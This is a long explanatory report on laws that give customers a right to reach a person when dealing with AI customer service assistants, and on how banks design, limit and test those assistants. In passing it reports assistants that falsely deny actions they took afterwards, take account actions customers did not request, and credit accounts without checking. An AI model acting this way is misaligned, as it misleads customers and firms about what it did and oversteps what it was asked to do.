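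*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that a business that must answer everyone within five minutes has to employ enough people for peaks in demand. It also pointed out that these peaks are a main reason businesses use chatbots.

The number of minutes the law allows for reaching a person makes a large difference to how many agents a bank needs. Suppose each agent handles ten calls an hour. Normally 600 customers an hour ask for a person, and the bank has 62 agents, slightly more than it needs. A payment fault then raises demand to 720 an hour for two hours. By the end, 200 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 19 minutes. With 64 agents, the longest wait would have been 15 minutes. Keeping it under five minutes would have taken 70 agents.

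With appointments, the bank would need no extra staff. It normally has spare capacity for 20 calls an hour, so it could call all 200 customers back over the next ten working hours. Real calls arrive less evenly, and some callers give up, but the comparison should roughly hold. Moving to fifteen minutes removed a good part of the cost, and offering appointments removed more.

On 14 April the bill's author amended the bill to raise the limit to 15 minutes and the cap on total hold time to an hour, and to require only a good faith effort. The Assembly committee thought this last change significantly reduced the burden on businesses. The Assembly passed the bill 56 to 16. By late June the bill also allowed appointments and set a lower penalty for a first violation.

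CalChamber got many of the detailed changes it had asked for. The final law does not require a company without a phone line to open one. It uses the company's own hours, determines residence by account address, and exempts smart speakers and lines that only other businesses use. In late August, the Business Software Alliance still objected to the bill's effect on services between businesses in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), but the final law protects only natural persons.

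One change, however, made the bill stricter. The March version allowed penalties only for a "pattern or practice" of violations, a term CalChamber criticised as undefined. The legislature removed it, so a single violation can now bring a penalty.

Customers lost several protections in the same process. The March version required a complaints procedure for people who could not reach an agent. The April version required an estimate of the waiting time and let the customer choose between text, email and phone. The final law includes none of these requirements. As late as June, the option to ask for an agent had to be "clear and conspicuous". The final law instead requires it to be simple, and a business complies if its system accepts commonly understood commands, prompts, menu choices or spoken requests. A bank could argue that it complies if typing "agent" works, even if nothing on the screen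 mentions it. That leaves room for the tactic in the earlier containment example, where the bank made the handoff button harder to find.

Fifteen minutes is also longer than most customers say they would wait, so a business could meet the limit every time and still lose most of the people who ask for an agent. The Senate committee cited a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more.

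### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a different kind of rule on 20 October 2026. It would apply to companies of any size doing business in the city, and would cover any customer service system in which technology handles all or substantially all of the communication. The rule would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person.

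The draft rule relies on a *rebuttable presumption* rather than a fixed time limit. According to Brinsa, the city would presume that a business is breaking the rule if it runs an automated system and offers no way to reach a person. The business could then try to show that its system serves customers well enough without one.

The approved route to a person is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If no agent is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may instead state the hours when people are on duty, promise a callback within a stated time, or direct the customer to an email address, contact form, live chat, text line or phone number.

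This right is weaker than the name "right to a person" suggests. A bank that offers an upset customer a contact form because its agents are busy may have complied. But outside office hours, New York's rule would require more than California's. The Fresno customer who asks at nine in the evening has no rights under AB 1609 until morning, while the bank would at least have to tell a customer in Queens when or how she can reach someone.

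The draft would also make it a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice for a business that promises customer service to repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that do not address their problem, or to give them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong answers. The city could then act on doom loops even if the customer never finds the right words to request an agent.

*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) lists fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 from the third onwards. These amounts would be negligible for a large bank, but the business would also owe restitution to the customers it harmed, which could cost much more.

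The city had a practical reason to write a specific rule against doom loops. New York already has a general ban on unconscionable conduct, but WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the department cannot currently challenge an unconscionable practice until it completes a lengthy rulemaking process. This is a good reply to the argument that general duties are enough. A bill introduced on 12 November would let the department act faster.

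Consumer groups have played a larger part in New York City than in California. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that the city cited the group's research with a Columbia Law School centre. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, told reporters that companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and block refunds. He also said he wanted other cities and states to copy the rule. The city called it the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

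The rule was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote on 17 November, two days before the scheduled public hearing. Levine has said the start date depends on how many comments the department receives, and companies will then get a transition period. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate would go further than the city or California, with a five-minute limit for reaching a person by phone. It would apply to companies with at least 100 employees and more than $50 million in revenue.

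### The EU and Spain

The European Union gives consumers of financial services a right to a person. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026, covers contracts consumers make at a distance, such as on a bank's website or in an insurer's app. A firm must explain a proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. If the firm explains it through online tools such as chatbots, she has a right to human intervention on request, in the same language as the information she received before the contract.

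This right is strongest before the customer signs a contract. Someone comparing two insurance policies, for example, can insist on speaking to a person. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases", which the Directive does not define. A disputed overdraft fee might qualify, but a bank could reasonably argue that the provision covers help with understanding a contract, not refund requests. The Directive sets no time limit for providing a person. Its rules on explanations also do not apply where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular financial product.

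EU data protection law already lets people obtain human intervention when a firm makes certain important decisions about them entirely by computer, such as refusing a loan. The newer right does not depend on any decision. A consumer can use it because she does not understand what the chatbot has told her. (Article 50 of the EU AI Act deals with a different matter, telling people that they are talking to a machine.)

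Spain has gone much further on ordinary customer service. Its Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, bars suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms, as well as large companies in other sectors, from using automated systems as the only way for customers to get help. On calls, 95% of customers who ask for a person should reach one within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

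| | When the duty applies | Time limit | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | A customer asks for an agent during business hours | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day (good faith effort) | Private businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York City, proposed rule | A business uses an automated customer service system | None; an estimated wait or an alternative | Any company doing business in the city | $525, $1,050, then $3,500, plus restitution |
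| Directive (EU) 2023/2673 | A consumer using online tools asks for a person, mainly before signing | None | Firms selling financial services to consumers at a distance | Set by each member state |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | A customer asks for personal attention | Three minutes on average for 95% of calls | Suppliers of basic services, and large companies | €150 to €100,000 |

Spain's standard will test the claim that five minutes is infeasible. A percentage target is also more practical than a limit for every call. A company can exceed the time limit for one customer in twenty and still comply, which leaves room for occasional delays, and a regulator can check compliance from call records without deciding whether anyone acted in good faith.

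### The objections that remain

Industry opposition continued after the April amendments. The Assembly committee's April analysis lists the California Bankers Association as "oppose unless amended," and the Senate's June analysis lists it among the opponents. Neither analysis includes the bankers' reasons, but CalChamber and InternetWorks, a group of internet companies, explained theirs.

CalChamber predicted higher prices, layoffs and business failures, and said that companies might need hundreds or thousands of extra call centre staff, but its letter gave no dollar estimate. Most of those staff would have been needed for the compulsory phone lines and the five-minute limit, both of which have been dropped. The remaining cost is probably highest for companies that have cut their human service to almost nothing, which are the companies the law's supporters had in mind.

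A right to a person can still make service worse for some customers. If people with simple questions skip an assistant that would have answered those questions, customers with a disputed charge or a lost card wait longer. The law lets a business offer the assistant first, as CalChamber wanted, provided it transfers customers who ask for a person.

InternetWorks complained that a free app, a paid subscription, a business tool and an online marketplace would all face identical rules. This was already partly out of date in June, because the bill excluded free services. A better version of the objection, which InternetWorks did not make, is that the same limit of 15 minutes, or an appointment on the next business day, applies to a late parcel and to a stolen bank card. That may be stricter than anyone needs for the parcel, but it is far too slow for the card.

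Many problems in regulated services are urgent. An energy supplier that gives a customer an appointment for tomorrow has complied with AB 1609 even if her son's breathing equipment may lose power tonight. Other laws, which AB 1609 leaves in force, may require the supplier to act sooner. A law written only for regulated services could have set different time limits for different kinds of problem.

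**The effect on AI.** InternetWorks also argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties to all users, so companies would go back to static help pages. That was a fair reading of the bill in April, when it covered only businesses that made a chatbot available. The final definition of a large private business drops that condition. A company without a chatbot owes its customers the same access to an agent, so removing a chatbot would not free it from that duty.

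Both groups said that phone service can be less safe than a secure website because companies record calls, and the recordings contain personal information. This was a strong objection to compulsory phone lines, but it is weaker against the final law, which lets a company without a phone line provide human agents by chat or another existing channel.

The Reason Foundation noticed that the March version did not require companies to record their response times, so the attorney general would have had to prove repeated delays from complaints alone. The legislature did not add that requirement, and it removed the complaints procedure, which was one of the few sources of evidence. A prosecutor could have staff call a bank and time the wait, but under a good faith standard, a long wait does not prove that the bank failed to try. To show that, the prosecutor would need the bank's staffing plans and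 call forecasts.

Reason would replace the time limits with a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. This standard would not penalise a bank whose assistant returns the $35 in one minute, and it would catch a bank that promptly connects everyone to agents who can do nothing. But somebody has to decide whether a problem is resolved, and the bank will be tempted to count every customer who stops replying as resolved. A customer who asks for a person is usually saying that the assistant has not resolved her problem.

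New York's draft would require figures that could make such a standard workable. At least once a year, businesses would have to count the automated interactions that were resolved without a transfer, and those involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. A bank that reported high numbers of both would need to explain why so many customers were returning. The second figure would still miss people who give up for good, so a regulator would need to ask a sample of customers what happened.

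## The dispute over how freely an assistant may answer and act

Laws on liability and customers' access to human staff still leave firms to decide what their assistants may say and do. The cautious view is that an assistant in a regulated service should give only approved answers and take only a short list of actions. Under a more permissive approach, it should compose its own answers and settle cases, and the firm should judge it by its results, as it would a team of human agents.

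Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, argues for caution in American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*. He says the most popular language models now answer without hallucinating about 98% of the time, and that a bank cannot accept errors in the other 2%. Bank of America (2026) counted nearly 700 million interactions with its assistant, Erica, in 2025. If each had been a question and 2% of the answers had been wrong, customers would have received nearly 14 million wrong answers that year.

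The counterargument is that an approved answer also fails the customer when it does not fit her question. Steven Ramirez, a consultant who sees merit in Erica's design, told American Banker that language models can draw inferences about unfamiliar situations better than a more rigid system can. A fair comparison would count both wrong and missing answers. Gopalkrishnan gave an error rate for language models but none for Erica.

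In practice, firms choose among three designs, which differ in how much the language model controls.

### Selecting an approved answer

The most restrictive design sorts each message into a category. Bank of America calls the category an *intent*, meaning a curated answer or workflow for one kind of request. Typically, software called a classifier scores each intent by comparing the message with examples of that intent. If the best score is above a threshold, the system runs that intent. Otherwise it gives the customer a list to choose from or offers to connect them with a person. The system also extracts *entities*, the details an intent needs, such as a name or an amount.

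Erica, which Bank of America launched in 2018, has more than 700 intents. If a customer types that she wants to send Jorge $20 from her checking account for last week's lunch, Erica selects the payment intent, finds Jorge in her contacts, fills in the amount and memo, and shows her the details to confirm.

A language model can sort customers' requests without writing anything to the customer. Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, worked this way in 2025, according to VentureBeat. The app turned speech into text, and the bank's software replaced personal data with placeholders before a Google model, Gemini Flash 2.0, read the message. The model returned the intent and entities. The bank's systems then restored the personal data, did the calculations and carried out the request.

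Fargo passed a billion interactions in March 2026, according to Wells Fargo (2026). The bank's later customer guide, *Artificial intelligence and you* (2026), does not name a model, but it also describes a system that works out what a customer wants by comparing the customer's words with earlier conversations. American Banker reports that US banks with assistants built on large language models do not yet offer them to customers. Fargo is consistent with that report only because its language model does not write the replies customers receive.

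With this design, a firm can guarantee the wording because staff have read every sentence a customer can receive. They can also include any notice the law requires, such as the request for written confirmation under Regulation E. The same intent produces the same answer each time, which makes the system easier to test.

The firm cannot guarantee that the classifier picks the right intent or that the answer suits the customer's circumstances. The overdraft customer's message might match an intent about goodwill refunds, which wouldn't help her if she never opted in. To help her, the bank needs to have already written a workflow that checks whether she opted in and then chooses between two texts.

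The design leaves some questions unanswered, and the threshold determines how many. If a bank receives 1,000 messages, a system with a low threshold might answer 900 of them, 45 wrongly, while one with a high threshold might answer 700, seven wrongly. The higher threshold reduces the error rate among answers from 5% to 1%, but another 200 customers have to look elsewhere.

Adding intents reduces the number of unanswered questions, but slowly. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, began with 200 to 250 intents, according to CIO Dive. The bank has updated it 75,000 times in about seven years, or nearly 30 times a day, with a team that includes linguists, lawyers and compliance staff.

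It is hard to tell how many questions Erica still leaves unanswered. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports that over 98% of users find what they need. Forrester's *A Peek At Bank Of America’s AI Playbook* also gives 98%, but as a containment rate. If both figures come from the same count, they show only that few users went on to a human agent. Customers also arrive about 60% of the time through a home page of insights and notifications, so many interactions may involve no question.

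Erica's version for corporate clients handles only about 43% of inquiries without passing them to a person. Corporate clients may ask harder questions, or the bank may count inquiries differently. Either way, the 98% figure is a poor guide to how much of a bank's customer service this design can handle.

### Writing from retrieved documents

In the second design, the model writes its answer from passages retrieved from the firm's documents. It can answer a question nobody foresaw, combine two policies, or explain a term again in simpler words. It cannot change anything in the customer's account, so a person or another system still has to pay any refund that is due.

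Here the firm can guarantee the model's inputs. It decides which documents are in the library and can log the passages the model received. It can also have code reject any draft containing an amount or date that doesn't appear in those passages. That check would catch an invented $25 refund limit, but it would miss a real $25 limit for business accounts that the model quotes to a customer with a personal account.

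The firm cannot guarantee that the answer follows from the passages. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the best model completed fewer than half of its tasks even when it had exactly the right documents.

Another problem, according to Ramirez, is that a model asked the same question five times gives five different answers. Different wording is harmless if the amounts, conditions and deadlines agree, so a firm should compare those rather than the wording.

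This design leaves fewer questions unanswered, though the firm again chooses how many. It can instruct the model to decline whenever the search finds nothing relevant, which leaves more customers without help, or let it answer anyway, which produces more guesses. A bad guess is also harder for customers to notice than a bad match, because a fluent answer based on the wrong passage, unlike a list of irrelevant topics, doesn't show them that the assistant has misunderstood.

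Some banks use language models to help staff but don't let them write answers to customers. In 2024 Citi's analytics chief, Promiti Dutta, said customer-facing language models were still too risky, and described a system in which the models assisted human agents instead. In July 2026 Bank of America added generative AI to the tool that more than 18,000 of its service representatives use. The tool summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps, and has cut the average call by nearly a minute, according to *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026). Representatives can stop a bad suggestion before the client hears it, but they have little time to check suggestions during a call.

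Bank of America is also testing a compromise at Merrill, its wealth management business, where representatives search a library of about 10,000 answers. The guidance on a dead client's account is a six-page presentation, so the bank is trying out a model that writes a short answer from it for a person to review and approve. If this works, approved answers will take much less work to produce, and a bank could offer customers far more than 700 of them without sending anyone unreviewed text.

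### Acting through account systems

The most permissive design also lets the model call functions that change an account, such as those that refund a fee or cancel a policy. The model looks something up, uses the result to select the next step, and repeats this process until it determines that the case is finished. This design should leave the fewest customers waiting, because the assistant can complete a case without staff. But its mistakes can do more damage, because a policy cancelled in error stays cancelled after the chat ends.

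Action limits belong in the code of the firm's account system and not only in the model's instructions. The firm can guarantee which actions the account system will reject, but not that the model will choose the right action or, as the false denials in Huyut's tests showed, describe it truthfully afterwards. For example, a refund function that rejects any amount over €50 enforces that limit even if the model misreads its instructions or a customer talks it into an exception.

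A refund limit per conversation, like the €50 in Huyut's simulated bank, does not cap total refunds. A customer who opens ten chats might collect €500, and a bank with 10,000 refund conversations a day could lose up to €500,000 before anyone noticed a fault. The bank also needs a limit per customer over several months, and a daily total at which all automatic refunds stop.

These ceilings protect the bank from an assistant that grants too much, but they don't help the overdraft customer whose refund the assistant wrongly refuses. To protect her, the bank needs a rule that automatically returns the fee when the record contains no opt-in.

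A confirmation step, like the screen Erica shows before a payment, requires the customer to approve the details before the assistant acts. It works best if the software builds the screen from the same data it will submit. If the model writes the summary separately, the customer might approve $20 while the request contains $200. Confirmation catches only mistakes the customer can recognise, such as a payment to the wrong Jorge. Customers probably cannot tell whether they are eligible for a refund, and a scam victim will willingly confirm a payment to the scammer.

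Some US banks set stricter limits on AI agents that customers bring from elsewhere. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), these agents may see accounts at big banks but may not move money on their own. A bank cannot know what instructions an outside agent has received, as it can with an assistant whose instructions it writes itself.

Limits restrict what a system may do, but they do not show whether its way of deciding has changed since the firm validated it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes this weakness in automated trading, and it applies to limits of every kind. Suppose a supplier updates a bank's model, and the share of refund requests it grants rises from 40% to 70%. Every refund may still be under the bank's €50 limit, so the bank will notice the change only if it also tracks the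 share of requests granted.

### Fixed workflows and the pharmacy prototype

A *fixed workflow* sets the order of the steps in a conversation and the conditions for moving from one to the next. In its strictest form, code determines the next step and the model only interprets the customer's replies.

Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, explain why they moved away from the strict form. They are building a system to counsel people buying emergency contraceptive pills in Finland, where the pills need no prescription but the law requires counselling. They divided the task into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as checking the time since intercourse and asking about conditions that make a pill unsafe.

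The first version followed fixed states and was too rigid to be useful. For example, the project's medical table lists "severe malabsorption disorder", but a customer is far more likely to say she has coeliac disease. A system that recognises only the table's terms would miss the warning.

The new version uses three *agents*, language models with separate tasks. One talks to the customer and writes its own replies instead of choosing from approved answers. It follows a written specification that gives each step a goal, a risk score from 1 to 5, a test of success, a way to handle errors and a next step. Another agent translates the customer's description into the table's terms, and the third uses those terms to list the safe pills.

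The researchers at first let the model pick the terms itself, but it often took the first of several matches or reused the customer's word. They now give the agents tools that search the table and return the most similar terms. If several come back, the agent should ask the customer which one she means.

The first search accepts a similarity of 0.6 or more. As a safeguard, the agent that lists the pills searches again with a threshold of 0.8, which is meant to tolerate small misspellings such as "astma" for "asthma". However, the second search cannot undo a wrong match from the first. For example, the antihistamine hydroxyzine and the blood pressure drug hydralazine score 0.73 on a common measure of spelling similarity. If a table listed only hydralazine, the first search could substitute it for the customer's hydroxyzine, and the second search would then find a perfect match.

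The prototype also shows that describing a workflow to a model does not enforce it. Sabel and colleagues found that when a conversation departed from the specification, the model could be confidently wrong and skip a step. A bank or pharmacy could prevent skipped steps by letting the model phrase the questions while code blocks the next step until it has recorded an answer. This would guarantee that the system asks every question, but it could still misunderstand a reply.

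The paper reports no test results. The researchers recommend that people supervise any such system at first and reduce the supervision as it proves reliable. They suggest that a pharmacist could check a summary of the conversation at the checkout, before the customer gets the medicine the model recommended.

### Klarna's results

The best-known permissive deployment belongs to Klarna, a Swedish company that offers "buy now, pay later" plans and holds a banking licence. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, answers questions and also manages refunds and returns. According to OpenAI, in its first month in 2024 the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. They finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

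The fall in repeat inquiries is the best of this evidence because it suggests that the assistant solved more problems, although customers who give up do not write again either. The figure of 700 agents implies that each agent would have handled about 150 chats per working day. At 11 minutes each, those chats would take 27 hours, so the comparison works only if agents handle several at once. None of the figures measures wrong answers or wrong refunds.

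Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person.

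Fortune (2025) described this as a reversal, but Klarna kept the assistant. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski clarified his comments within two weeks. In PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, he says AI has led Klarna to hire more people for customer-facing "always human" roles.

By November 2025 he claimed that the assistant did the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna reported that its headcount at the end of that year was 49% lower than three years earlier, and credited AI with making its staff more productive. The headcount figure covers the whole company, so it does not measure how many people now answer customers.

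Klarna's experience therefore suggests that a firm can judge an assistant by the wrong results, but it is weak evidence that permissive assistants fail. In American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, the consultant Theodora Lau describes the same mistake at banks. Some banks count "calls deflected", she says, and a quick but inaccurate answer scores well on that measure.

Klarna has since given an assistant more freedom. On 17 November 2026 it let a small group of early users try one that helps with shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). The company's announcement, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), says the assistant finds a product, buys it for the customer, and takes no payment until the product arrives. This delay makes a mistaken purchase easier to undo than a mistaken bank transfer,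 so shopping is a safer place to try this much autonomy.

Itaú's rollout to all its customers is a larger experiment with generative AI.

### What Hong Kong and Singapore ask

Supervisors in Hong Kong and Singapore have addressed generative AI directly but have not chosen one of the three designs. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, issued a circular on generative AI and consumer protection. The HKMA holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for the AI's decisions, and asks banks to define the scope of customer-facing uses and validate the models. Banks should tell customers that they use generative AI and, as far as practicable, let them opt out or ask for human intervention.

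The strictest of the HKMA's expectations is that a human should keep control during the early stage of deployment, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. This could mean that staff check every reply before the customer sees it, which would make the assistant a drafting tool, or that they review samples afterwards, which would let it answer customers directly from the first day. A bank in Hong Kong therefore needs to agree with its supervisor on what control means and when the early stage ends.

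The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk at all financial institutions. Under the proposal, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring in proportion to the risk. An assistant that gives branch opening hours would need far lighter controls than one that pays refunds.

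### Which disagreements measurement could settle

The dispute is partly about timing. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in June 2026 that the bank keeps Erica "constrained enough to give the right answers", but that free-form agentic AI will replace it someday. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 the bank built an updated version of Erica's architecture for newer models. Emmett Higdon, an analyst at Javelin Strategy and Research, thinks a newer model could use the data connections the bank has already built for Erica, which are probably the most expensive part.

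When to switch is largely a factual question. A bank could run 1,000 real messages through an approved-answer system and one that composes its own answers, and have staff count the wrong and missing answers from each. The 98% that Gopalkrishnan cites is a general figure for popular models, which could do better or worse on his own customers' questions. The bank should also give the same messages to its human agents. If they are wrong 4% of the time, a standard that rejects a machine for being wrong 2% of the time would reject them too.

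People have to judge, rather than measure, how many missing answers are worth accepting to avoid one wrong answer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a system limited to approved answers gets two wrong and leaves 30 unanswered, while a system that composes its own answers gets five wrong and leaves five unanswered. The composing system gives three more wrong answers but leaves 25 fewer questions unanswered. The approved-answer system is then better only if a wrong answer is more than about eight times as harmful as a missing one.

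That ratio depends on the question. If the assistant wrongly explains how to order a chequebook, the customer loses a few minutes, so letting the assistant compose its answer is probably better. But a wrong answer about whether her insurance covers an operation could cost her thousands, so she is better off with an approved answer or a person. A firm can sensibly use both designs and choose between them for each question based on how much harm an error would do.

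A firm should count customers' losses as well as its own when it estimates the harm from a chatbot's mistakes. The firm pays when the chatbot makes a false promise, as Air Canada did, but the customer usually bears the loss when the chatbot wrongly refuses to help.

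## How accurate assistants are and how firms test them

Each view rests on an assumption about how often assistants are wrong. People who think general duties are enough assume that a careful firm can find its assistant's mistakes before they do customers much harm. Supporters of a right to reach a person assume that assistants will keep failing often enough for customers to need that option. Those who take the cautious view of design assume that a model that writes its own replies will make too many errors for a regulated service. Those who take the permissive view assume that a firm can measure those errors well enough to judge an assistant by its results.

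An accuracy figure such as "95% accurate" is useful for testing these assumptions only if the firm says which errors it counted, who marked the answers, and how many conversations they marked.

### Kinds of error

The best-known error is inventing facts, as when Aesthetify's chatbot made up specialist titles for two doctors. This is also one of the easier errors to detect, because nothing in the firm's documents supports the claim.

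Outdated documents produce errors that look well supported. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) gives an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. A Google AI summary put the cost of setting up a charity at £40 by post or £13 online, while the current fees for incorporating a company are £124 and £100. The wrong figures probably come from an old fee schedule. An assistant that copies a firm's documents perfectly will make the same mistake if the firm leaves such a schedule in its library.

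An assistant can also apply a correct rule to the wrong customer, such as by explaining the goodwill policy to an overdraft customer who never opted in and so owed no fee. In one task by Shi and colleagues, a customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes when it is still reviewing one of them. Many models credited her account without checking.

Omissions are harder to find, because an answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. "You can ask us for a goodwill refund" is true for the overdraft customer, but leaves out that the bank should never have charged her. A marker who checks only what the answer says will pass it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build assistants for banks and other organisations, gives credit only if the assistant reaches the right outcome and tells the customer every required fact.

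Finally, an assistant can take a wrong action. According to an update by Shi and colleagues, many models do what the customer asked but also take actions the customer did not request, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. Others do the right things in the wrong order. One simulated customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so she is denied the increase if the model handles her requests in the order she made them.

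Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed conversations and sort them into groups. The approximate shares of failures were 23% for poor searching and unjustified assumptions, 14.5% for misunderstood links between products, 5% for wrong order, and 4% for too much trust in the customer's word. More than half of the failures fall outside these four groups. None of the four consists of invented facts, so a firm that tests only for hallucination would miss them all.

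### Marking the answers

The basic method is to collect questions, have experts write an ideal answer to each, and compare the assistant's answers with theirs. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) does this for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services from official guidance. GDS's DSIT record, published in October 2025, lists factual precision and factual recall among its measures.

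Precision is usually defined as the share of the assistant's claims that are correct, and recall as the share of the required facts that it included. If the ideal answer about an overdraft fee contains five facts, and the assistant makes four claims, three of which match, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A firm needs both figures because low precision points to false statements and low recall to omissions.

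A second method checks whether the passages the assistant retrieved support each claim in its answer, a property called *groundedness*. The check doesn't require an ideal answer for comparison, so a firm can run it on live conversations. It does not detect outdated documents, because an answer copied from last year's fee schedule is fully grounded. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) accordingly lists groundedness and factual accuracy as separate criteria, alongside completeness, relevance, reliability and reputational safety.

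Experts are too slow to read every answer, so firms increasingly use a second language model as a judge. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compared a model judge with four people who labelled 168 images, a different task from marking customer service. Pairs of people gave the same label only 58% of the time on average. Their average weighted kappa was 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

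That result reflects well on the judge but poorly on the people. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) gathers similar evidence of inconsistency among human examiners in education. In one UK clinical examination, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In another case, 28 computing graders using the same marking scheme showed almost no agreement. The paper concludes that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation.

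A bank can start by having two employees mark the same 200 answers separately. If they often disagree, the marking scheme is probably too vague, and the bank should fix it before comparing a model judge's marks with theirs. Employees should agree far more often on "Did the answer say that no fee was due?" than on "Was the answer helpful?"

A model judge may also favour one system's style over another's, and adding test questions does not remove that bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured this on four sets of general questions. On three of them, two judges marking 30 questions gave more reliable scores than one judge with any number of questions. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 questions to match them. A firm with a single judge may gain more from adding a second than from doubling its test set. The second judge should be a different model, since a copy is likely to share the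 first one's mistakes, as Huyut's reviewer did when it miscounted the days in a withdrawal period.

Some errors need no judge at all. Ordinary code can check whether $35 reached the customer's account.

### How many conversations to test

Suppose a bank tests its assistant on 300 random conversations and finds no serious errors. If a fraction *p* of all conversations contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, up to about 1,000 of them could still contain a serious error.

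If a test finds no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is roughly three divided by the number of conversations tested. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 conversations without a serious error. If it finds one, it needs about 4,700 conversations in total.

The calculation assumes the markers notice every serious error. If they miss half, finding none in 300 conversations is consistent with a serious error rate of 2%. The calculation also assumes the test conversations resemble real ones, which they will not if the bank's own staff write them in tidy sentences.

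A good overall result can hide a bad one for a small group. If only 60 of the 300 conversations concern disputes, the error rate in disputes could still be almost 5%. The same applies to customers who write in a less common language. A bank can test extra conversations about disputes, bereavement or fraud and report each result separately.

The result holds only for the version the bank tested and the customers it had at the time, so sampling has to continue after launch. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* describes a tool that summarises asylum cases for UK Home Office officials. Sample checks found higher error rates in use than in the pilot. The campaign group also objects that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the sample was large enough, because 0.3% of a million conversations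 would be 3,000, which is plenty, but 0.3% of 10,000 would be only 30.

### Being right every time

Testing each question once also cannot show whether the assistant would answer it correctly again. If eight customers ask about the same fee and the assistant has an independent 95% chance of answering each one correctly, the chance that all eight get a correct answer is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Researchers write this measure as *pass^k*, the chance that a model succeeds in all *k* separate tries at a task. It is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the chance that it succeeds at least once. Pass@k may be the better measure for a programmer who can run the code and keep the version that works. A bank's customer, however, usually gets one answer and cannot tell whether it is correct.

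*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows that accuracy on a single try can overstate how consistently a model is right, even on easy questions. Its 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants, test things most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

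The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they tested single questions without documents or tools, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A text-only assistant avoids those errors, but an energy supplier that asks customers to photograph their meters should test its assistant on pictures separately.

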